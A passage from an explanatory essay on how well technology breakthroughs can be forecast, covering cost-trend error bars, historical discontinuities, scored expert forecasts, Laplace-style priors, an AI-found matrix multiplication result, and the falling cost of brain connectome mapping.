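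The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year. With a carry-over of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. This correction raises the standard error for solar panels 20 years ahead from 0.87 to 1.18, which is a factor of 3.2 in cost or nearly 12 years in timing.

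They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the match is partly circular. Estimating the carry-over directly from each technology's record gave an average of only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Even so, one number fits 20 horizons and gives roughly the right proportion of large and small errors, which is impressive.

The choice of technologies is a bigger problem. The researchers used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost was falling, but a forecaster partway through that record couldn't have known. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Experts had expected it to be cheap, and for decades their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. The error bars therefore apply to technologies whose costs keep falling, and a forecaster has to judge first whether a technology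 will be one of them.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. For a forecaster who wants a date, what matters is the ratio of the volatility to the drift. The simple formula, applied to Farmer and Lafond's figures with an assumed 30 years of data for each technology, gives these standard errors for a forecast 20 years ahead:

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Volatility *K* | Error in cost | Error in timing |
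|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 4 | 3 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | Factor of 120 | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 2.4 | 9 years |
| Aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | Factor of 1.6 | Over 20 years |

Aluminium has the most predictable cost of the four, but the date when it will reach a given cost is the hardest to predict. When something improves by only 2% a year, a small error in its forecast price equals many years of progress. A forecast of brain emulation has the same weakness if it depends on when a slowly improving instrument will reach some threshold.

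### Jumps ahead of the trend

A steady trend is a poor guide if progress often comes in leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searches for discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers collected suggested inventions that might have caused one, such as the cotton gin and penicillin. For each, they looked for a metric with a historical record and extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential.

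They then measured the size of each jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

Researchers examined 38 trends in technological progress. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. Many of the trends before the jumps were too short or too noisy for these figures to mean much. When the researchers counted only the jumps they judged to be clear breaks from the past, 12 trends still had one of more than a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

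The atomic bomb is the largest of the well-known jumps in technological progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of each. This figure had risen from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years. In 1945 it reached about 4,500, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

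Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are another example of a sudden jump. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule it out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. A year later a related ceramic did so at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by several degrees a year for some time.

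Grace found that 15 of the trends changed pace sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a forecaster who has just been surprised by a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

The sizes of these jumps depend heavily on what is measured and how the earlier trend is drawn. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for the faster-than-exponential growth in the size of warships. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

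Some jumps could also have been predicted from a different trend. In 1919 a plane crossed the Atlantic without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly that far. Grace thinks that someone who watched rockets improve could likewise have predicted the sudden arrival of missiles that crossed the Atlantic in minutes.

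### Which technologies get into the sample?

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its proportions are much too high for technology in general. The group describes them as a loose upper bound and acknowledges in its account of the methods (AI Impacts, 2019) that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases. The proportions also have a small downward bias, because the researchers examined some trends over only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

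Farmer and Lafond's sample probably favours established products that kept improving. A technology gets into a price database if people have made and sold it in a recognisable form for years, and the researchers then removed the ones that had stopped improving.

The two studies also measured different things, which may explain more of the contrast than the sampling does. One ambitious engineer can break a record for height or speed by a huge margin because the record depends on a single object, whereas a cost usually reflects a whole industry. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features, such as ship size, but 0.7 for everything else. Even the atomic bomb did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, although the cost data are poor. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

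The trends AI Impacts studied averaged one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have about a 2% chance of such a jump within a 20-year forecast. The figure is rough because selecting dramatic cases raises it and including long early periods with hardly any data lowers it. All ten events in Grace's list except the Pyramid of Djoser came after 1800. In the two cases the group studied in artificial intelligence, progress looked smoother than its reputation. The ratings of chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet did not cause a jump of that size in image recognition either, although the earlier trend covered only two years.

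### Scoring the experts

Prices have the advantage of needing no interpretation. Most published technology forecasts are statements about what will exist by some date, and deciding whether they came true takes judgement.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that named a year for a particular event. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would have to come true between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of forecasts for 11 years or more ahead, even though the rule gives longer forecasts a wider window. The researchers excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

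These scores are very low partly because the test is hard. If Farmer and Lafond's error bars are right, even a sound forecast, made 20 years ahead, of when solar panels will reach a certain price would pass only 40 to 50% of the time. The published long-range forecasts passed much less often, so most of them can't have been as good as a simple trend.

Fye and colleagues tested nine possible influences on forecast accuracy, and only the time span and the method had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about dates. Forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later, so adding a few years to every technology forecast probably wouldn't correct the errors.

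*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found much greater accuracy in 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists rated each forecast on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for sensing, communications and computing, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

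The gap between 14% and 76% comes largely from the scoring. Kott and Perconti asked whether a forecast had come true by 2020, so it scored the same whether that happened in 2002 or in 2018. They also removed qualifications such as "it is possible" and excluded forecasts too vague to judge. Their list includes opposite predictions, such as that aircraft will carry powerful lasers and that aircraft will not have laser weapons, and one of each pair is likely to be right. Most seriously, they acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 without being forecast, so a forecaster can score very well and still miss the most important invention.

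The few other long-range studies fall in between. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. Kott and Perconti add that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, which Albright attributed to trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti also describe a study of 18 predictions about mental health care over 30 years, of which 13 were right, a result that someone tossing a coin would match or beat about one time in 20.

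*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reviewed research on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is hard to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so if half of their predictions came true, nobody can tell whether that is a good result. There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with. Often nobody had planned to check them, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

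He also commissioned a larger study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. It set out to score at least 400 long-range forecasts, but treated all of them as predictions of the year something would first happen. That makes little sense for a forecast of, say, the population in 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* advises against drawing major conclusions from the study's results.

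Better-designed forecasting tournaments mostly cover politics and economics over months. In one, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance on questions a year away. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate at a year as at four months. That is encouraging, but it does not show that anyone can predict technology 30 years ahead.

### What a price record cannot date

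*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of breakthroughs were poor forecasts, and suggests that people could do better by watching which technologies are already improving quickly. This is good advice for technologies whose progress people can already measure. Farmer and Lafond, for example, could give solar panels a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013 because they had 33 years of price changes to work from.

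But a technology's price record begins only after the technology exists. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, and before anyone had made a practical solar cell there was no cost to extrapolate. In the formula, *m* would be zero and the error would have no limit. For brain emulation, forecasters can extend the record of what it costs to map a connectome, with realistic error bars, but they have no record to extend for the first model that behaves like the brain it was copied from.

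## Can a breakthrough without a trend be timed?

People who think nobody can time such breakthroughs often tell two stories. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that anyone hoping to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and, while walking in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and frees more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first one in December 1942.

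In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

Both stories are somewhat weaker than they sound. Rutherford was talking about what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Some newspaper reports left out that qualification, including the cable that New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian printed in *Splitting the Atom* (1933). Rutherford was right about the knowledge of 1933, because Szilard could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until December 1938. Wright made his remark after a summer when his glider produced only about a third of the lift he had calculated. The brothers' authorized biographer gives the figure in that remark as a thousand years, not fifty.

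Even if they are all accurate, these stories can't show how often experts are too pessimistic, because people retell the spectacular misses and rarely the forecasts that proved right. Experts have also been too optimistic, as in Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion and Markram's prediction of a hologram. The stories do disprove the claim that the people closest to a breakthrough will always know it is near, since one counterexample is enough.

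### What Popper ruled out

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he attacked the idea that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state and justify next year's discovery now would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

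This rules out predicting the content of a discovery. It doesn't rule out putting a probability on the date. In 1939 Fermi sent word that Szilard's chain reaction was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said "10 percent", according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Fermi didn't know whether a splitting uranium nucleus would free enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. He could still say how likely he thought it was. (One success doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate, either. That would take a record of many such estimates.)

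Popper's argument has some force because a forecaster must be able to describe the event. Nobody in 1890 could have given odds on a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Brain emulation is an intermediate case. Researchers can describe the finished model and the tests it would have to pass, but they can't list all the discoveries it depends on, as the worm's missing signals showed. Forecasters therefore have to base the probability on something cruder than a sum of known steps, such as how long people have already been trying.

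### Waiting without getting closer

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that as long as a breakthrough has not happened, the probability that it happens in the next year stays the same. Radioactive decay works this way, so an atom that has lasted a billion years is no more likely to decay in the next year than it was at the start. A research problem may be similar if people keep trying unrelated ideas and learn little from their failures about what will work.

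With a hazard rate of 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years. After 30 years of failure, the average remaining wait is still 20 years. The wait is also very unpredictable, with about a 5% chance of lasting a year or less and a 5% chance of lasting more than about 58 years.

If failures steadily eliminate the possibilities, the hazard rate rises, as it does for someone looking for a key in ten drawers. But forecasters usually don't know the hazard rate of a scientific problem. A long run of failures suggests that the rate was low all along, so a reasonable forecaster's estimate of the remaining wait gets longer.

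The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that success has the same unknown chance *p* every year. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Someone who knows nothing about *p* might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and average over them:

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

In the same way, the probability of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the probability of *m* more failures after *n* have already happened, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success within the next *m* years is whatever remains:

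1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. By 2026, 40 years had passed without a minimal emulation of the worm, so the chance of one in the next ten years is 10/51, or about 20%. If the count starts instead in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap set out how to build an emulation, only 18 years had passed without success, and the chance is 10/29, or about 34%.

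The difference is clearer in the date by which the estimated probability reaches 50%. Laplace's formula gives 50% when *m* is *n* + 1, so the wait ahead is always about as long as the wait so far. Counting from 1986 gives 2067, and counting from 2008 gives 2045. Starting the count 22 years later makes the forecast date 22 years earlier, although nothing about the worm has changed.

Either start date is defensible. Modellers have had a wiring diagram since 1986, but few people have ever worked on the problem. One could also argue for starting in 2023, when Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. That start gives a 71% chance of a breakthrough in the next decade.

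### A less hopeful first year

Laplace's formula is so sensitive to the start year because its estimate for the first year is far too high. With no failures so far, it gives a 50% chance of success within a year. Starting from 1986, that means a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 1987, which nobody believed at the time.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, corrects this. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his basic model keeps Laplace's yearly trials and their constant but unknown chance of success. But Davidson starts with a distribution that favours small values of *p*. If *f* is the chance of success in the first year, his version becomes

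*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

With *f* at one half, this is Laplace's formula. For the worm, smaller values give these chances of success in the next ten years:

| Chance assumed for the first year | Counting from 1986 | Counting from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 34% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% |

The starting date hardly matters in the last row, where the answer depends almost entirely on *f*. Davidson chose his values of *f* by looking at comparable achievements. For example, mathematicians had resolved famous conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. For artificial general intelligence, he chose a central value of 1 in 300 and counted from 1956, when the field got its name. By the time of his report, 65 years had passed without success, and the formula gives a 4% chance of success in the 15 years to 2036.

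Counting years ignores how much work people do in them. If the next decade brings as much research on the worm as the past 40 years did, it counts as roughly 40 years of trying, and Laplace's rule gives 49% instead of 20%. Davidson made a similar but more cautious adjustment for AI. He counted percentage increases in the total research so far, so an extra year of one person's work counts for less as the total grows. He did the same for computing power. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, and he thought other reasonable assumptions could give anything from 1% to 18%.

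That now looks much too low, but he deliberately left out nearly everything specific to AI, including how well existing systems worked, and meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust. Forecasters have gained a lot of evidence for adjusting it since 2021. They have much less evidence about worm emulation, so they have to rely more on the starting point there.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same explanation posted on the forum LessWrong, called the approach "useless". He argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, and that the chance of success on the first trial may be unrelated to the chance on later ones. The first objection is partly answered by the table, which shows that the choice of starting year matters little when *f* is small. The second is harder to answer, because a new instrument or method can suddenly change the chance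 of success, and a count of earlier failures won't reflect that change.

### One big step or many small ones

Problems that researchers solve in many steps are easier to time. If a step has a constant hazard rate and takes *a* years on average, the standard deviation of its length is also *a* years. Suppose a project consists of *k* such steps, one after another, and the lengths are independent. The average total is *ka*. Variances add, so the variance of the total is *ka*² and its standard deviation is *a*√*k*. Relative to the average, the spread is

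*a*√*k* / *ka* = 1/√*k*

For a project that takes 40 years on average, the number of steps makes a big difference:

| Equal steps | Standard deviation | Done within 20 years | Takes over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 39% | 14% |
| 4 | 20 years | 14% | 4% |
| 16 | 10 years | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |

A project with only one step is the hardest to time, and observers can't see any progress until it is finished. If a project has four steps, they can see when three are finished and revise the average remaining wait to ten years. But if a one-step project is still unfinished after 30 years, the forecast is the same as on the first day.

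The benefit depends on the steps being similar in size. Suppose a 40-year project has ten steps that average one year each and one that averages 30. The standard deviation of its total length is about 30 years, roughly the same as for the hard step alone. Brain emulation may well be like this. Imaging and proofreading consist of a huge number of small tasks, so their total time should be fairly predictable once the work is under way. But learning to infer what a neuron does from its structure could be one very long step.

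The steps also have to be independent. If a new tool or a funding shortage affects all of them together, the errors no longer cancel, and the spread is wider than 1/√*k*.

### A thousand years in two months

For decades, researchers seemed to be solving matrix multiplication in small steps. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that is enough for very large grids. It can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries.

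Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) reports that in 1969 Volker Strassen apparently set out to prove that multiplying a pair of two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. His method extends to larger matrices because any large matrix can be split into four blocks and treated as a two-by-two matrix, and each block can be split the same way. Doubling the width *n* of the matrices then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81, instead of *n* cubed.

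By 1990 other researchers had lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.3755, but then progress almost stopped. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall called the gains since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They used AI to help tune a calculation with about 7 million adjustable numbers. They note that every improvement in the past 40 years had come from one technique, the laser method.

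In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. At the average pace since 1990, getting from August's record to 2.25 would have taken about 1,000 years. The faster pace between 1969 and 1990 was no better a guide, since someone extending it in 1990 would have expected 2.25 by about 1996.

The small gains did not lead to the answer. Le Gall and two colleagues had shown years earlier that a wide class of variants of the laser method could never get below about 2.3078. Specialists therefore had good reason to expect that a large improvement would need a new idea, but they could not tell from this when somebody would have it.

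The idea came from multiplying polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, rebuilt the proof in a more explicit form within a month. He encodes *c* + 2 polynomial products so that only *c* multiplications are needed. Most of the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves a gap in the combined result, and he uses the gap to carry part of an extra product. Repeating this in many variables and converting the result into matrices gives any exponent above

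(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

For large *c* the two logarithms are close to 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2, or 9/4. With *c* at only 10 it gives 2.367, which beats everything the laser method had achieved. The algorithm is useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous.

Much of the necessary mathematics was old. OpenAI's argument, which takes only 13 pages according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), relies on a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same bound with a variant of a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced by 1990. The result didn't depend on a new instrument or measurement, so somebody might have found it in 1995 or 2015. A low, roughly constant chance of a breakthrough each year describes the history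 up to 2026 better than the trend does.

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't be lower than 9/4, which settled the question. Most researchers had expected the answer to be 2. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number than by the prospect of proving any limit above 2. This fits Popper's argument quite well. Specialists had guessed the discovery's content wrongly, but they could always have given odds on its date. Laplace's formula, counting from 1969, would have put the chance of settling the question in the following year at 1 in 59.

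No one could have used such a formula to foresee why the rate changed. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked one model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The results included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one published list. At Davidson's historical rate of one in 170 per year, mathematicians would settle about three of 500 such problems annually, so 90 solutions is roughly 30 years' worth. The comparison is loose because the lists differ, but it shows how far off a forecast could be if it treated the problems as independent when one tool could solve many of them in the same week.

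That tool did have a trend, since AI had been getting better at competition mathematics. Anyone who followed its progress had reason to think that many kinds of open problems were more likely to be solved, but predicting which ones would have been much harder.

### The smoke and the alarm

Even if a breakthrough has early signs, people still have to recognise them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people will not agree on the signs of human-level AI until it is too late to do much about it. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

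Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two people who had been told to ignore it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets everyone know that they can leave without looking foolish. He expects plenty of signs before human-level AI arrives, but no event that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what the signs mean.

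He claims that key developments very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", and his historical evidence includes Wright and Fermi. A user replied in a MetaFilter thread, also titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than he had been alive.

Both can be right. Someone who correctly believes that an event has a low, constant hazard rate will seem too optimistic for decades, because their forecast date keeps receding, and then too pessimistic five years before the event. Under a constant rate, there are no signs to miss. Yudkowsky's argument matters more for breakthroughs with visible steps, such as the chain reaction. The discovery of fission in 1938 was a very strong sign, and physicists argued about it, as Fermi's 10% estimate shows.

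Yudkowsky also describes asking a conference panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist said that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%. The prediction narrowly held, as language models passed 80% later in 2019, after the two years had ended.

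In response to the challenge, one early reader said she was confident that nobody would build strong AI within five to ten years using only concepts already published by 2017. The ten years end in late 2027. Her prediction now looks much less safe, because today's language models are still mostly based on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described four months before Yudkowsky's essay.

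In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested watching for "canaries", achievements that would signal human-level AI well in advance, including fully self-driving cars. Commenters on *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that canaries help only if they leave ample time before human-level AI arrives. Canaries can also be achieved gradually. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in several American cities for years, but only in some places, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as full self-driving.

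The release of ChatGPT came closer to being an alarm than Yudkowsky had expected of any event. AI researchers moved their forecasts much earlier after it, but their combined forecast still put machines that can do every task more than 20 years away, so even such an obvious sign didn't produce agreement that these machines were near.

Specialists can also overlook a published breakthrough. OpenAI's November proof depends on a new result about logic circuits that check a list for repeats. The result shows that the number of components must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been trying to prove such a limit since the early 1970s. The result was in the paper's abstract, but Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI did not announce it separately, and that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, one of two outsiders who spotted it, could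 not tell whether anyone at the company had noticed. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result.

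## What do present forecasts say, and does AI bring the date forward?

Connectomes have the clearest price record of anything that brain emulation needs. Schons estimates that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. He gives fruit flies as his example, while Zanichelli and colleagues give larval zebrafish. Mapping a whole brain for roughly a billion dollars would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human.

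The fall from $16,500 to $100 over the 38 years to 2024 is 165-fold, or about 7.4 halvings, which is one about every five years. At that rate, a further 10,000-fold fall to $0.01, or 13.3 halvings, would take nearly 70 years.

Mammalian neurons also cost more than small animals' neurons. A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, but Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, makes it about 6,500 times as large. The average mouse neuron therefore takes up some 13 times as much tissue, and its branches give software more chances to go wrong. Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. The starting price makes a large difference to the date:

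| Billion-dollar map of | Cost per neuron now | Further fall needed | Date at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse | $100 | 10-fold | 2041 |
| A mouse | $1,000 | 100-fold | 2058 |
| A human | $100 | 10,000-fold | 2093 |
| A human | $1,000 | 100,000-fold | 2110 |

This trend is very crude. It joins two points from different species, and the first comes from people tracing neurons by hand. Two points give no measure of volatility, so nobody can put reliable error bars on the result. Several groups also think new methods have already broken the trend.

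### Where the money goes

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Twenty microscopes would have to run in parallel for about five years, and the whole project could take 17. Payne works at E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops cheaper ways to map brains, and he compares Wellcome's costs with what he expects from his own group's methods:

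| Step | Wellcome's estimate | With E11 Bio's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | A tenth as much |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $800 million | Tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Mostly automatic |

Proofreading accounts for about 86% of the cost at the bottom of Wellcome's cost range. Payne's figure of more than 95% holds only at the top. Without proofreading, the project would still cost $1.1 billion, so a really cheap mouse map also needs cheaper imaging and tracing.

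Google's PATHFINDER reduces the proofreading. It first divides the images into short stretches of nerve fibre and lists the ways they might join up. A neural network then scores each candidate by how much it looks like a real neuron. Its developers trained it on thousands of reconstructions that people had checked, so it can reject joins that would give a neuron implausible branches, curves or proportions. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports a test on all the axons (the long output fibres of neurons) in a piece of mouse cortex. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method, which would let people proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as previous estimates assumed.

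Schons describes PATHFINDER as one of the algorithms that eliminate human proofreading, but people would still have a lot to do. He estimates that they can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour with it. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading a whole one would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 working years. A later result implies nearly the same total. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which experts could not tell from real ones. This cut its errors by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, the total before this improvement was about 3,600 person-years.

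Schons's figures of $1,000 and 40 hours per mouse neuron imply a wage of $25 an hour. At that wage, 3,600 person-years would cost about $180 million. That is a tiny fraction of Wellcome's estimate but more than some people now hope to pay for the entire map.

Proofreaders could also accept a less complete map. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used the male fly's connectome to test software that picks out the most useful corrections. With it, proofreaders could have made 90% of the merges with 20% of the effort. Nobody yet knows whether an emulation can do without the other 10%.

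### Swollen brains and coloured neurons

A light microscope can't distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many of the structures that matter in a brain are 10 to 20 times smaller. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak it in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. The polymer swells and stretches the tissue evenly, to about 20 times its original width in the best recent versions. Two points that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them.

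Expanding brain tissue 20-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 8,000. A mouse brain would fill about four litres and a human brain almost ten cubic metres, so laboratories have to cut a large brain into blocks and keep track of how they fit together. But with this method, they can use antibodies to label the receptors that electron microscopes miss.

Payne expects expansion microscopy to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, but *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) reports that nobody had yet built a high-throughput system for it. The paper describes existing electron microscopes as the most reliable near-term route to imaging a whole mouse brain, though it predicts that expansion microscopy will become an alternative fairly soon.

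E11 Bio's own method, PRISM, labels neurons so that software is less likely to confuse them. The researchers use genetic methods to make each neuron produce a random selection of small protein tags, which together act as a barcode. Under the microscope, each tag appears in its own colour channel. If a fibre disappears at a damaged section and two candidates emerge on the other side, the software can pick the one with the matching barcode, whereas in a grey image it would have to guess from the shape.

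With 18 tags, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so about 270 neurons would share each barcode. That may not matter much, because the software mostly has to distinguish neighbours. Each additional tag also doubles the number of barcodes, so with 33 tags, fewer than 1% of a mouse's neurons would share a barcode with any other, if all the combinations were equally common. In practice some combinations will be more common than others, and the method also has to reach nearly every neuron.

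In December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years at a hundredth of the previous cost. Schons also gives estimates of about $100 million and about five years. The arithmetic is consistent with that cost. Cutting the cost of imaging to a tenth would bring it to $30 million, and making tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper would bring the second step to between $8 million and $80 million, assuming that aligning the images gets cheaper too. But the total stays near $100 million only if barcodes remove most of the proofreading that PATHFINDER leaves. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions, which is easier to believe.

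The budget is also too small to store the raw images. Payne says storing those of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than a billion dollars, so software would have to compress them as they arrive. If biologists later need a feature the software discarded, they will have to scan another mouse.

### What has happened since

Payne's plan called for increasing the amount of tissue and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year. Two years into the five-year plan, the largest finished connectome is still a fly's. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the map of the male fly's 166,000 neurons as the result of a decade-long partnership that included years of human checking. A mouse has over 400 times as many neurons.

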